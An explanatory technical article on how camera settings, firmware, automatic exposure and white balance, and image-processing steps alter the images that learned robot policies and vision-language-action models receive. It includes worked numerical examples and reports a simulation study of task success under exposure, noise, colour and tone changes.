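# How camera settings, firmware and image processing affect learned robot policies

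## What happens to a camera image before a robot policy sees it?

A learned robot policy is a model that maps camera images, often along with joint positions and a written instruction, to robot actions. Many policies are trained by imitation learning, in which a person guides the robot through a task many times and the model learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a vision-language model that was pretrained to relate pictures and text. Researchers usually score a policy by its rollouts, which are attempts at a task that each count as a success or a failure.

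Before a camera image reaches the policy, it passes through an image pipeline, a chain of a dozen or more processing steps. Some run on the sensor chip, some in the camera's firmware (the software stored in the device itself), some in the driver that connects the camera to the computer, and some in the robot's own program. If a setting anywhere in this chain changes after training, the policy receives different pixels from the same scene. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. Research on vision-language-action models (VLAs) has mostly overlooked this shift. *RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) observes that such work typically starts from finished colour images and so treats the processing behind them as fixed and neutral to the task.

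### Where the processing runs

Most of the processing happens in the image signal processor (ISP), the hardware or software that turns raw sensor readings into an ordinary colour image. Where the ISP runs determines who can change its settings.

In many cameras the ISP is inside the housing. RealSense (2026), whose D400 depth cameras are common on robot arms, builds colour processing into the complete camera, so the computer receives images the ISP has already finished. Ordinary webcams work the same way, and users can change only the settings the firmware exposes. Apache's copy of the USB descriptor for Logitech's HD Pro 920 webcam (the list of controls that the device reports to a computer) includes exposure time, gain, white balance, sharpness, contrast and saturation, but not demosaicing, denoising or colour correction. More controls may exist. The Linux kernel's *The Linux USB Video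 Class (UVC) driver* explains that manufacturers can add their own, which ordinary camera programs find only if someone has mapped them to standard controls.

A Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, has the opposite layout. Its camera module sends unprocessed readings over a ribbon cable to an ISP on the computer. According to Raspberry Pi's *Camera Algorithm and Tuning Guide* (2025), a kernel driver passes settings to the sensor, while open-source algorithms in libcamera, a Linux camera library, choose the exposure and ISP parameters for the next frame. These algorithms load a tuning file for each type of camera. The owner can inspect and edit the algorithms and tuning files, but a software update can also change them. A patch posted to libcamera in May (2026) adds a tuning file with a colour matrix for the OV01A10 sensor to a folder that had listed only a generic "uncalibrated" file.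 After such an update, the same hardware could produce different colours.

The sensor can also do some of the processing. For example, OmniVision's OV5647 offers automatic exposure, white balance and black-level calibration on the chip (da Silva, da Silva and colleagues, 2023, *ISP Meets Deep Learning*).

### From light to RAW

The sensor gathers light for the length of the exposure, and an amplifier multiplies the signal before the chip converts it to a number. To a first approximation, a pixel's reading is

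r = g · (t · L + n) + b

where L is the light reaching the pixel per second, t the exposure time, n the noise, g the analogue gain and b a small offset, the black level. Readings stop at the sensor's maximum, and anything brighter clips to that value. Doubling t and doubling g both double the brightness. The longer exposure collects more light, at the price of more motion blur, whereas the higher gain amplifies the noise along with the signal.

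In a USB camera, the firmware sets both values, either through an automatic loop or at the driver's request. The Linux kernel's *Camera Control Reference* says drivers should ignore manual exposure changes while automatic exposure is on, so a script that sets the exposure time without first turning off automatic exposure may fail silently.

The offset b is partly deliberate. libcamera's *Camera Tuning Guide* explains that it keeps noise around zero from producing negative values, which the sensor would cut off. Raspberry Pi gives 64 as a typical black level on a scale of 0 to 1023. The ISP subtracts the black level, leaving values roughly proportional to the light received. Sensor readings that the ISP has not yet turned into a picture are called RAW.

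Many pipelines also brighten the corners of the frame here, because lenses pass less light towards the edges. *Flat-field and colour correction for the Raspberry Pi camera module* (2019) reports that the first Raspberry Pi camera used a fixed correction table and the second used an adaptive, proprietary algorithm. Swapping one module for the other therefore changes the correction as well as the sensor.

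### From RAW to a colour picture

Each pixel sits under a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Demosaicing estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Two-thirds of the colour values in a finished picture come from this interpolation (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021, *Mobile Computational Photography*).

Denoising then averages pixels that look alike, and how it does this often depends on the gain. Raspberry Pi's software estimates the noise from the current gain and passes the estimate to the denoiser. A policy trained on low-gain images may therefore receive images with smoother surfaces when the gain rises, even if the denoising settings stay the same. On the Raspberry Pi 5, the ISP also averages each pixel with the previous output frame where the two are similar, so an image can contain traces of the previous one.

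White balance divides each colour channel by the estimated strength of that colour in the light, so that grey surfaces come out grey. A colour-correction matrix then mixes the three channels, because colour filters differ between sensors. Slides on libcamera from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, give two examples. Under a warm lamp at 2676 kelvin, the new red value is 2.022 R − 0.419 G − 0.603 B. Under bluer light at 4650 kelvin, it is 1.939 R − 0.675 G − 0.264 B. The weights add up to one in both cases, so the matrix changes saturated colours but not greys. Raspberry Pi's software picks the matrix from the white-balance estimate, so an error in that estimate also affects the matrix.

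The next step is the tone curve, a nonlinear mapping from linear light to stored pixel values that compresses the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 levels into the 256 of an ordinary image. Sharpening exaggerates brightness differences at edges. USB cameras often let users adjust both. The control listing in Kurokesu's *Manual USB camera settings in Linux* (2016) has a gamma setting from 72 to 500 and a sharpness setting from 0 to 6, with automatic exposure and white balance on by default.

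Manufacturers seldom publish the rest. Delbracio and colleagues note that two manufacturers can tune the same ISP hardware differently, and that a manufacturer may sell the same camera with different colour settings in different regions.

### From the camera to the model

A full colour frame is large, so many cameras compress it before sending it over the cable, either as JPEG or in a format that stores colour in less detail than brightness. The format depends on what the robot's program requests and how much data the connection can carry. RealSense lists the D400's formats separately for USB 2.0 and USB 3.1, and plugging the camera into the slower port can change which formats are available.

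The computer then decodes the frame. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of mismatches between training and deployment software, found that the common libraries OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg decode the same JPEG into slightly different colour values. This is partly because some use a faster version of the underlying transform.

The robot's program handles the remaining steps. It first arranges the colour channels as red-green-blue or blue-green-red, and if the order is wrong, a red block appears blue. In LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library, users set this order in the camera configuration, along with resolution, frame rate and rotation (Hugging Face, *LeRobot documentation*). The program then crops and resizes the image to the model's input size. *SysNoise* found that at this step, too, the same interpolation method can give different results in different software packages. Finally, the program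 normalises the pixel values, typically by subtracting a mean and dividing by a measure of spread, both specific to the model.

Training images may go through more processing than live ones. LeRobot saves demonstrations as encoded video by default, according to Hugging Face's *Video encoding parameters*, so a policy can learn from frames that have passed through a video codec and then run on frames that have not.

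| Step | Usual place of control | What can change it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure time, analogue gain | Sensor registers, set by firmware or host software | An automatic mode that is on by default |
| Black level, lens shading | Firmware, or a tuning file on the host | A new tuning file, a different camera version |
| Demosaicing, denoising | ISP, often with no user control | A firmware update, a change in gain |
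| White balance | Firmware loop or driver setting | A restart that restores the default |
| Colour matrix, tone curve | Firmware, or a tuning file on the host | A software update, a regional variant |
| Sharpening | Firmware, often with a driver setting | A restart that restores the default |
| Compression | Firmware, in a format the robot software requests | A slower port, a new resolution |
| Decoding, channel order | Libraries in the robot software | A package update |
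| Crop, resize, normalisation | Robot software | An edited configuration, recomputed statistics |

Some of these changes are obvious. In a forum thread, *Lerobot Camera Backend Issues*, a user describes cameras that stopped working overnight and suspects an automatic package update. An update that shifts the decoded colours by a few levels is harder to notice because the cameras keep working. Camera firmware can also affect images in less obvious ways. Intel's errata for the D400 series list a fault that could leave the colour camera at the wrong exposure at 60 frames per second, which a later firmware version fixed. Demonstrations recorded before that fix could differ in brightness from images taken after it.

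Written as one function, the chain for a single frame is

x = (normalise ∘ resize ∘ reorder ∘ decode ∘ compress ∘ sharpen ∘ tone ∘ matrix ∘ balance ∘ denoise ∘ demosaic)(r − b)

where x is the policy's input and the function on the right acts first. The order varies. The FOSDEM slides put white balance before demosaicing, and the pipeline in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (2022) sharpens before it denoises. Order matters because many of the steps do not commute: halving the values before a tone curve with a gamma of 2.2 is equivalent to multiplying them by 0.73 after it. Later software cannot fully undo the chain either. Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019), in *ISP4ML*, note that denoising, white balance and tone mapping have no perfect inverse, since they discard noise or rely on statistics of the original image that are no longer available.

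### One grey patch, two causes

A patch that reflects 18% of the light is a standard calibration target, and libcamera's guide tells users to expose calibration shots so that the patch measures about 18% of full scale. If the tone curve is a plain gamma of 2.2, a linear value v becomes 255 · v^(1/2.2), so the patch's value of 0.18 is stored as about 117. At half the light, its linear value is 0.09 and its stored value is about 85. Halving the light therefore lowers the stored value by 27%. If normalisation maps 0 to 255 onto −1 to 1, the policy receives −0.08 at the original light level and −0.33 at half the light.

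A different tone curve changes these numbers even when the light stays the same. The standard sRGB curve, which Liu and colleagues use, gives 118 and 85, close to the plain gamma. The example curve in Raspberry Pi's guide gives about 129 and 78. Decoding the Raspberry Pi values with the plain gamma makes the brighter patch seem to have received nearly a quarter more light and the dimmer one nearly a fifth less. No single exposure adjustment would reproduce both changes.

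A stored value of 85 can also have more than one cause. Half the lamps may be out, or the exposure time may be half as long. The policy's input is x = f(s, θ), where s is the physical scene and θ is the pipeline's settings. The action that completes the task depends on s, so the robot has to reach somewhere else if a cup moves. If only θ changes, the old action is still correct. Dimming the lamps changes s, but usually not in a way that requires a different action. Automatic exposure makes the effects of scene and settings even harder to separate, because it adjusts θ in response to s.

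A clean test of the pipeline therefore holds s fixed. Liu and colleagues did this in simulation by processing the same RAW observation in different ways, varying one factor at a time.

### Why a policy can depend on such values

A person would recognise the grey patch whether its value was 117 or 85, but a policy might not, because the demonstrations may not determine which visual cues it learns to use. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on visual imitation learning, gives the example of a cup that always stands beside a bowl. A robot trained on those scenes could locate the cup by looking at the bowl and still succeed in every training example. The paper shows that, for linear policies, when inputs are correlated in this way, infinitely many sets of weights fit noiseless demonstrations perfectly.

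The same algebra applies to a camera whose settings stay fixed during the demonstrations. Let each row of a matrix X hold one training image with the average image subtracted, and let W hold the policy's weights, so that XW gives the actions. Let v be a pattern of pixel change that is absent from the demonstrations, such as a slight overall shift toward warmer colors, so that Xv = 0. Adding any multiple of v to the columns of W leaves every training action unchanged. If a new camera setting then adds δv to each image, the action changes by δvᵀW, which the demonstrations don't constrain. Training may still produce weights that ignore v, but the data don't require this.

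Real policies are nonlinear and real pipeline changes are rarely one fixed pattern, so this argument covers what can go wrong but not how often it does. Pretraining on pictures from many cameras, or random colour changes during training, would supply some of the missing variation. The argument is still a reason to take little reassurance from validation on held-out demonstrations from the same rig. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) similarly argues that a policy that relies on a nuisance variable, such as a dashboard light in a driving task, can predict held-out expert actions well and then fail once it is in control.

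### How small errors grow or fade

Being in control matters because each action affects the next image. Let e be the gripper's distance from the demonstrated path, and suppose that at each step the distance becomes

e(next) = a · e + b

where b is now the small error that the altered pixels cause and a is the share of the existing offset that survives the step. Take b as 1 mm. If the policy corrects half of any offset it sees, a is 0.5 and the error settles at 2 mm, which many grasps would tolerate. If the policy makes no correction, a is 1 and the error reaches 20 mm after 20 steps. With a at 1.1, where each offset leads to a slightly larger one, it reaches 57 mm.

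Which case applies depends on the policy as well as the robot. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the robot's dynamics are stable, because of feedback between those dynamics and an imperfect policy. The paper also finds that expert data with good coverage avoids this growth, even under unstable dynamics, and offers preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid it too. Demonstrations that include recoveries from small mistakes can help provide such coverage.

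A pipeline change is hard to recover from in this way. A new tone curve or white balance affects every frame and can push the action in the same direction each time, so the errors may not cancel out as random ones can. The policy also has to use the altered images to estimate its offset, so the change can weaken the correction and raise a as well as b.

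## How do automatic exposure and white balance alter the image?

Automatic exposure and white balance are control loops that change a camera's settings while the robot works. Auto-exposure adjusts exposure time and gain to keep image brightness near a target, and auto white balance scales the colour channels to cancel the tint of the light. Both loops use the image, which depends on the objects in view as well as the light, so a dark arm or a red block can change the settings even when the lighting is constant.

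### How auto-exposure works

The camera measures the brightness of a frame, compares it with the target and corrects the exposure of later frames. Raspberry Pi's software divides the image into regions and takes a weighted average,

Y = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Yᵢ is the brightness of region i and wᵢ its weight. If Y is half the target, the exposure has to double. The weights define the metering mode. Equal weights measure the whole frame, and spot metering measures a small area at its centre. In the centre-weighted mode of one libcamera tuning file, the weights run from 3 down to 0, so an arm confined to the zero-weight regions would leave the average unchanged.

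The auto-exposure brightness target usually applies to linear pixel values, before the tone curve. The finished images may therefore have a much higher or lower average than the target, according to *Exposure Auto*, a manual page from the industrial camera maker Basler. Auto exposure can also limit the brightest pixels. One rule that Raspberry Pi describes keeps the top 2% of pixels at or below 0.8 of full scale to prevent clipping, so a reflection on a metal gripper could darken the whole picture.

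Cameras damp these corrections because a control loop that reacts too strongly can overshoot and oscillate. Basler's *Brightness Adjustment Damping* adds that, without damping, objects moving in and out of view can disrupt the exposure. Damping values do not transfer reliably even between Basler cameras, since a lower value speeds up the loop on some models but slows it down on the ace GigE series.

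Raspberry Pi's default adjustment speed is 0.2. If the loop closes a fifth of the remaining gap to its target at each frame, about 11% of the gap is left after ten frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. Some cameras take longer. A developer using an STMicroelectronics board reported in *STM32N6ISP* (2026) that exposure took 20 to 30 frames to settle.

The first frames after start-up can be badly exposed for the same reason. Raspberry Pi runs the loop at full speed for ten frames and recommends discarding the first six. Nigam described occasional overexposed images from a RealSense camera in *D457 Autoexposure leading to overexposed frames*, and a reply on the support forum suggested skipping about five frames. According to Hugging Face, LeRobot captures a warm-up frame by default because some cameras need time to adjust.

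### A dark arm enters the view

Suppose a table that reflects 0.4 of the light fills the view, and the loop has settled so that a table pixel has a linear value of 0.18 and a stored value of 117. A dark arm that reflects 0.05 then covers 40% of the frame. With equal metering weights, the mean reflectance becomes

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26

To restore the target, the loop raises the exposure by 0.4/0.26, or about 1.54 times. Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field*, give the formula for the effect on a pixel:

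new value = f(k · f⁻¹(old value))

where k is the ratio of the new exposure to the old one and f is the camera's curve from light to stored values. For a plain gamma of 2.2, the stored value rises by a factor of 1.54^(1/2.2), or about 1.22.

| | Table only | Arm in view, old exposure | Arm in view, settled exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table pixel | 117 | 117 | 142 |
| Arm pixel | none | 45 | 55 |
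| Mean linear value | 0.18 | 0.117 | 0.18 |
| Mean stored value | 117 | 88 | 107 |

The policy's input for the table rises from −0.08 to 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the room light has not changed. The mean stored value is also misleading, because it ends up lower than at the start although every visible point on the table has become brighter.

The effect depends on the metering weights and the arm's colour. If the regions behind the arm carry 70% of the weight, the table pixel rises to 180, but if they carry 10%, it reaches only 122. A white arm with a reflectance of 0.8 instead lowers the table pixel to about 100, given equal weights and the same 40% coverage.

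### Blur, noise and frame rate

FLIR's industrial cameras let users choose whether the auto-exposure loop raises exposure time or gain first, according to the manual *Auto Algorithm Control*. In the mode that minimises noise, the camera keeps the gain at 0 dB until the exposure time reaches its limit. In the mode for fast motion, it starts from a short exposure, 5 milliseconds by default, and raises the gain first. Raspberry Pi alternates between raising exposure time and gain, following a preset list, so each total exposure has one fixed pair of values.

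A gripper moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 10 mm during a 33-millisecond exposure. If a 640-pixel-wide image spans 400 mm, this motion blurs the gripper's edges over 16 pixels. A 5-millisecond exposure reduces the blur to about 2.4 pixels but collects less than a sixth of the light. Gain can restore the brightness, but where the random arrival of light is the main source of noise, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of about 2.6. Control loops that adjust only the exposure time cannot raise the gain to compensate for a shorter exposure, a drawback that *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (2021) notes in several earlier methods.

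A correctly exposed frame can still be a poor input. In *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017), a built-in auto-exposure loop used a long exposure and high gain at 50 and 200 lux, which are dim indoor levels. This brightened the picture as a whole but overexposed the area around the object, the gain added noise, and an object detector of that period failed. More elaborate loops are not necessarily better. Gamache and colleagues compared eight auto-exposure methods on outdoor robot localisation, and the classical one performed best. Neither study tested a manipulation policy.

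Frame rate also limits exposure time, since an exposure cannot outlast the interval between frames. Microsoft's *KSPROPERTY_CAMERACONTROL_AUTO_EXPOSURE_PRIORITY* gives the limit as 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. Many cameras have a dynamic frame rate setting that lets them lower the frame rate in dim light to allow longer exposures, such as 40 milliseconds at 25 frames per second. Basler's *Auto Function Profile* describes a compromise called Smart, in which the camera lengthens the exposure until the frame rate would drop, then raises the gain to its limit, and only then lowers the frame rate.

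If a camera slows down while the robot's program still runs at 30 steps per second, the program receives some images twice. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, dynamic frame rate is off by default, but a robot's cameras may have it switched on. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, tested policies on a low-cost arm with two USB cameras and found it on in both. In low light, repeated frames rose only from 10% to 13% on one camera and from 7.5% to 9.4% on the other, whereas halving the frame rate would have produced about 50%.

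*62% frame drops with auto-exposure enabled on 4x ZED X (GMSL2)* describes a user carrying four stereo cameras through a house with bright windows and dim hallways. The system lost about 62% of frames with auto-exposure on and none with exposure locked. The comparison used a single pair of short recordings on one system, and the system's software could be the cause.

Many mains-powered lamps brighten and dim 100 times per second on a 50 Hz supply and 120 times on a 60 Hz supply. An exposure that lasts a whole number of these pulses collects the same amount of light whenever it starts, which prevents flicker. At 30 frames per second on a 50 Hz supply, only exposures of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds meet this condition, so the camera has to adjust gain to reach the brightness levels in between. Raspberry Pi's software can avoid flicker this way, but only if a program supplies the pulse length.

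One of Cowling's cameras had its flicker filter set to 60 Hz on a 50 Hz supply. Suppose the filter set the exposure to 8.33 milliseconds, the length of one 120 Hz light pulse from a lamp on a 60 Hz supply, and the actual lamp's output varied smoothly by 50% either side of its average. The light collected could then vary from frame to frame by almost 10% either side of its average. A steadier lamp or a longer exposure would reduce the variation.

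### How auto white balance works

The classic way to estimate the colour of the light is the grey-world rule, which assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey. If the red average is higher than the green, the rule attributes the difference to reddish light and reduces red. The gain for each channel is

gain = reference mean / channel mean

For white balance, *FLARE-BO* (2026), a method for brightening dark robot images, uses the mean of all three color channels as the reference, while Raspberry Pi leaves green unchanged and adjusts red and blue relative to it.

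The rule fails when one strong colour fills much of the view. Take a grey scene with a linear value of 0.4 in each channel, and let a red object with values (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) cover a quarter of it. The channel means are

- red: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45
- green and blue: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.325

With green as the reference, the red gain is 0.325/0.45, or about 0.72. The grey table becomes (0.29, 0.4, 0.4), which is cyan. After a gamma of 2.2, its stored red value falls from 168 to 145 while green and blue stay at 168. Using the mean of all three channels as the reference gives the same tint in a slightly brighter image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, includes an exercise with a similar scene and says real cameras often add other cues for this reason, such as a detected grey patch or learned scene statistics.

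The grey-edge rule, which *Perception-Inspired Color Space Design for Photo White Balance Editing* (2025) lists among the variants of grey world, uses the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the pixel values, so a large plain object affects the result only along its outline. This rule can also fail. In the example, the only edge is between grey and red, where the channels differ by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so the rule would raise red by half. A real table usually has enough texture and other edges to reduce the error.

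Raspberry Pi's main algorithm chooses among lights that it expects to meet. Calibration shots of a grey target supply the list of candidates. For each one, the software applies the matching gains and checks how close to grey each region of the image becomes. It picks the light I with the highest score,

score(I) = log P(I) − Σ min(Δr² + Δb², 0.15)

where Δr and Δb are a region's distances from grey in red and blue, and P(I) is the prior probability of that light at the current brightness. The cap of 0.15 stops strong colours from dominating. In the red-object example, the red regions exceed the cap both with no correction and with the grey-world gain of 0.72. They add the same penalty each time, so the grey table decides the result and the cyan tint should largely disappear.

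Paler colours can stay under the cap. A beige table with red at 1.2 times its green and blue at 0.8 times has an error of only 0.08 in neutral light, and a warmer candidate could reduce that further. The software might then attribute the table's colour to the lamp. Raspberry Pi acknowledges that large objects of one non-grey colour may have too much influence.

The grey-world rule is also still used in libcamera's shared algorithms. The tuning file with the metering weights turns off the Bayesian method, so white balance falls back to grey world.

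Newer estimators are neural networks. *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences* (2025) explains that most of them train on RAW images from a single camera, because each sensor records the same colour differently. It adds that manufacturers often shift the result away from neutral to suit their own style. Two brands of camera would therefore not produce the same colours even if both estimated the light perfectly.

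Colours from Cowling's front camera could drift a long way under automatic white balance. One session was lit at about 500 lux, like the training recordings, but its images were warmer and 47% more saturated. A session at 45 lux matched the training colours closely. Room lamps were on in the brighter session, while the darker one had only screened daylight.

White balance usually changes more slowly than exposure. Raspberry Pi recalculates it every ten frames and sets its speed to 0.05. If each frame closes 5% of the remaining gap, the correction takes about 45 frames to close 90% of it, or a second and a half at 30 frames per second. If a red block made the table look cyan, some of the tint would remain for a second or more after the robot carried the block away.

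### Backlight compensation and autofocus

Backlight compensation changes the auto-exposure target. A bright window behind the workspace raises the image's average brightness, so ordinary auto-exposure shortens the exposure and leaves the objects in front too dark. FLIR's backlight mode corrects this wherever the objects are in the frame. Both of Cowling's cameras had backlight compensation on.

Autofocus moves the lens to sharpen part of the scene. An arm that passes close to the camera may draw the focus away from the table, and with many lenses, refocusing also changes the magnification slightly. Cowling's front camera focused continuously, while the wrist camera had a fixed focus. As with exposure, the Linux kernel's documentation says drivers should ignore manual focus commands while autofocus is on.

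### The robot's own motion changes the image

With fixed settings, the policy's input depends only on the current scene, apart from noise and any denoising across frames. With automatic settings, it also depends on recent scenes:

x(t) = f(s(t), θ(t))

θ(t+1) = h(θ(t), s(t))

Here h is the rule that updates the settings θ in response to the scene s. The robot's actions change s, which changes θ and therefore later images of everything in view. The same arm position can therefore produce different images. In the dark-arm example, at Raspberry Pi's default speed, a table pixel would have a value of about 130 a tenth of a second after the arm entered and 142 once the loop had settled. A policy that moves more slowly than the human demonstrator may receive combinations of pose and brightness that were rare in training.

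The link between motion and brightness can also become a false cue. If the table always brightens as the arm reaches over it, a policy could learn to judge the task's progress by that brightness. It would lose the cue under fixed exposure or with an arm of another colour. None of the experiments described here tests for this, but demonstrations from a single rig allow this kind of shortcut.

Recorded demonstrations cannot show how the camera's automatic adjustments would have responded to different actions. Gamache and colleagues faced this problem when comparing exposure methods, since each method would have captured different images along the same route. They recorded every scene at six exposure times, from 1 to 32 milliseconds, and built an emulator that generates the image for any exposure time, with an error below 1.78%. Ordinary robot datasets hold only one exposure per moment, so testing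 a policy on them leaves out the camera's reaction to the policy's own movements. Simulation is simpler with fixed camera settings. *LEGS* (2026), which trains humanoid robots on simulated images, calibrated those images to fixed exposure and white balance.

Stopping automatic adjustment preserves the effect of whatever was in view at that moment. Basler's Once mode adjusts exposure until the image reaches the target brightness, or for at most 30 cycles, and then holds the exposure fixed. If the dark arm covers 40% of the view during those cycles, the table's pixel value stays at 142 after the arm leaves.

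The scene in view when a camera starts can affect later images even when a program sets fixed values. In *Fixed sensor settings*, Greg describes an inspection camera whose program set exposure, gain and white balance at start-up. A white patch that was always in view had a value of about 150 if the camera had started with a dark scene and about 120 if a white object had been present. Greg could repeat the result and suspected an automatic step that the program did not override, but the forum thread did not establish the cause.

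### Fixed and wrist cameras

A fixed camera sees mostly the same table throughout a task, though the arm covers part of it at times. A wrist camera's view changes with every movement, and the object it approaches can grow to fill much of the frame. The grey-world rule would cut red to 0.94 of its value when the red object from the earlier example covers 5% of the view, to 0.72 at 25% and to 0.5 at 50%. As the gripper approached, the stored red value of the grey table would fall from 163 to 145 and then to 123. The colour shift would be greatest just before the grasp, when a precise view of the object matters most.

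The light reaching a wrist camera also varies more than the light reaching a fixed camera, because the gripper can cast a shadow and the camera can move into enclosed spaces. In *Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies* (2026), the wrist views become dark as a robot reaches into a washing machine for clothes. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so a long exposure during motion blurs the whole background, while a fixed camera blurs only moving objects.

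Cowling compared a brighter and a darker session, between which the light at the front camera fell by a factor of 10.7 and the light at the wrist camera by 10.2. The mean luma, the brightness of the gamma-encoded pixels, fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. At a gamma of 2.2, that is 7% and 38% less linear light in the images. Automatic exposure most likely compensated for the rest of the drop, though Cowling did not repeat the test with exposure locked.

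The wrist camera may have reached its exposure limit, or its auto-exposure loop may have had a different target. Cowling read the camera settings only after the experiment, and so cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. The averages also cover whole episodes and so depend partly on where the arm was. Cowling suggests using the first frame of each episode for a cleaner comparison.

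## Which image-processing changes reduce task success most?

Large exposure errors and heavy noise reduce success most, according to the most direct comparison so far. Liu and colleagues varied exposure, sensor noise, colour, tone and bit depth one at a time in simulation, and ranked exposure as the most influential and bit depth as the least. However, small errors often have little effect, and the order of the other factors depends on the model and on how much each one is changed.

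The study used two simulated benchmarks. On LIBERO, which has 40 tabletop tasks in four suites, it ran 2,000 rollouts per setting. On RoboTwin 2.0, it ran 650 rollouts per setting across 13 of the benchmark's two-armed tasks. RoboTwin's Hard scenes add random clutter, lighting, textures and table heights to the plain Easy scenes.

Four VLAs (π0, π0.5, Qwen3-PI and Qwen3-OFT) and two world-action models (WM4A-Cosmos and WM4A-Wan) ran on LIBERO. World-action models build on networks that predict video. Qwen3-OFT and a third world-action model, FastWAM, ran on RoboTwin.

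### Making RAW-like images from rendered ones

A simulator produces finished pictures, so Liu and colleagues ran a simple ISP backwards to get something like RAW. They inverted a contrast curve, T(z) = 3z² − 2z³, and then the standard sRGB curve. They then divided red, green and blue by 1.8, 1.0 and 1.7 to undo white balance, and rounded the result to 10 bits. Running the steps forwards returns the original picture, apart from rounding, so any change made in between is the only intended difference.

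This method leaves out several features of real cameras, including the colour-filter mosaic and the demosaicing errors it causes, lens effects, and manufacturers' own colour processing. The simple ISP also has no denoiser. Exposure is a single multiplier, so brightening an image does not add the motion blur of a longer exposure or the noise of a higher gain.

The rendered image has also already lost the detail in its brightest areas. A real camera can recover the texture of a shiny gripper with a shorter exposure, but darkening the rendered image only turns the white patch grey. The results show how policies respond to altered brightness, colour and noise, but not how they would respond to a particular camera.

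### Exposure

A one-stop change in exposure doubles or halves the light. On LIBERO, a one-stop error in either direction reduced the success rates of π0, π0.5 and Qwen3-PI by at most 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Their success rates were 91%, 96% and 84% with images darkened by three stops, but only 52%, 34% and 14% with images brightened by three stops. With four stops of brightening, no model on LIBERO reached 10%.

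Clipping explains much of the difference between brightening and darkening. Brightening an image by three stops multiplies the light by eight, which, with the study's curves, turns every stored value above about 86 out of 255 pure white. Darkening keeps pixels in the same order of brightness until too few distinct levels remain.

A further test separated the effects of wrong brightness and lost detail by rescaling the brightness of the altered images. When images were six stops too dark, π0.5 succeeded in 32% of rollouts. Rescaling the finished image raised this to 83%, and rescaling the RAW-like values raised it to 97%, so most failures in the dark images came from low brightness rather than lost detail. When images were four stops too bright, success was only 7% and 20% with the same two corrections, because clipping had destroyed the detail.

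For comparison, auto-exposure brightened the table by 0.6 stops in response to the dark arm in the earlier example. With a fixed exposure, the drop in light between Cowling's two sessions would have darkened the front camera's image by 3.4 stops.

Brightening images by just one stop can lower task success. In RoboTwin's Easy scenes, this change reduced Qwen3-OFT's success rate from 89% to 67% and FastWAM's from 95% to 67%.

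### Noise

To test noise separately from brightness, Liu and colleagues darkened each image by one to six stops, added noise and then restored the brightness. The noise had variance

σ² = 0.0004x + 0.00001

where x is the darkened pixel value. The first term represents the random arrival of light and the second the sensor's electronics. For a grey patch with a linear value of 0.18, the signal is about 13 times the noise after one stop of darkening, 5 times after three and 1.6 times after five.

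π0, π0.5 and Qwen3-PI kept 89% to 97% success at the three-stop level and 74% to 83% at four. At five stops they fell to between 10% and 41%. WM4A-Cosmos declined much sooner, to 76% at one stop and 12% at three.

The same sensor noise from a real camera might reduce task success less. The study added noise to images at the policy's small input size, whereas a robot's software usually shrinks a larger frame that is already noisy. Averaging four pixels into one halves the noise if it is independent between pixels. Denoising would reduce it further but could also remove fine texture.

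### Colour, tone and bit depth

The white-balance test shifted the colour of neutral surfaces in eight directions. The larger shift was 0.075 on a standard colour diagram. Daylight and a tungsten bulb are about 0.08 apart on that diagram, so the shift is almost as large as the error from leaving tungsten light uncorrected. The average scores of π0, π0.5 and Qwen3-PI over the eight directions were within one point of their original scores.

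WM4A-Cosmos's success depended heavily on the direction of the shift, ranging from 90% to almost zero even at the smaller shift of 0.06. Liu and colleagues report that the world-action models on LIBERO did better with warmer images than with cooler ones.

Another test multiplied colour intensity by 4.5 or 5.5 and rotated the hues, a far bigger change than a white-balance error. The same three VLAs still averaged 91% to 97% success. These high scores may be due to the tasks as much as the models. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that several VLAs relied on the remembered positions of objects in LIBERO. A policy that does this can succeed there without distinguishing colours, but it would fail to sort red blocks from orange ones.

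For tone, the study changed contrast around a luminance of 0.18:

logit(new L) = logit(0.18) + c · (logit(L) − logit(0.18))

where L is luminance and logit(L) = ln(L / (1 − L)). A c of 1 changes nothing. At c = 0.05, luminances from 0.01 to 0.9 are squeezed into the range from 0.16 to 0.21. At c = 12, a luminance of 0.15 becomes almost black, while 0.21 becomes 0.69.

Between c = 0.34 and c = 2.5, π0, π0.5 and Qwen3-PI lost little more than two percentage points of task success. The two curves in the earlier grey-patch example, a plain gamma and the Raspberry Pi curve, differ in contrast by a c of about 1.6, which is within this range. Such a difference could still matter to other policies. In RoboTwin's Easy scenes, c = 2.5 cut Qwen3-OFT's success rate from 89% to 65%.

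Bit depth sets the number of distinct values per colour channel. π0, π0.5 and Qwen3-PI kept at least 89% success with three bits, or eight values, and 82% to 92% with two bits. Reducing the RAW-like values to two bits did more harm, leaving 47% to 73% success, because levels spaced evenly on a linear scale leave few for the shadows.

### How far the ranking holds

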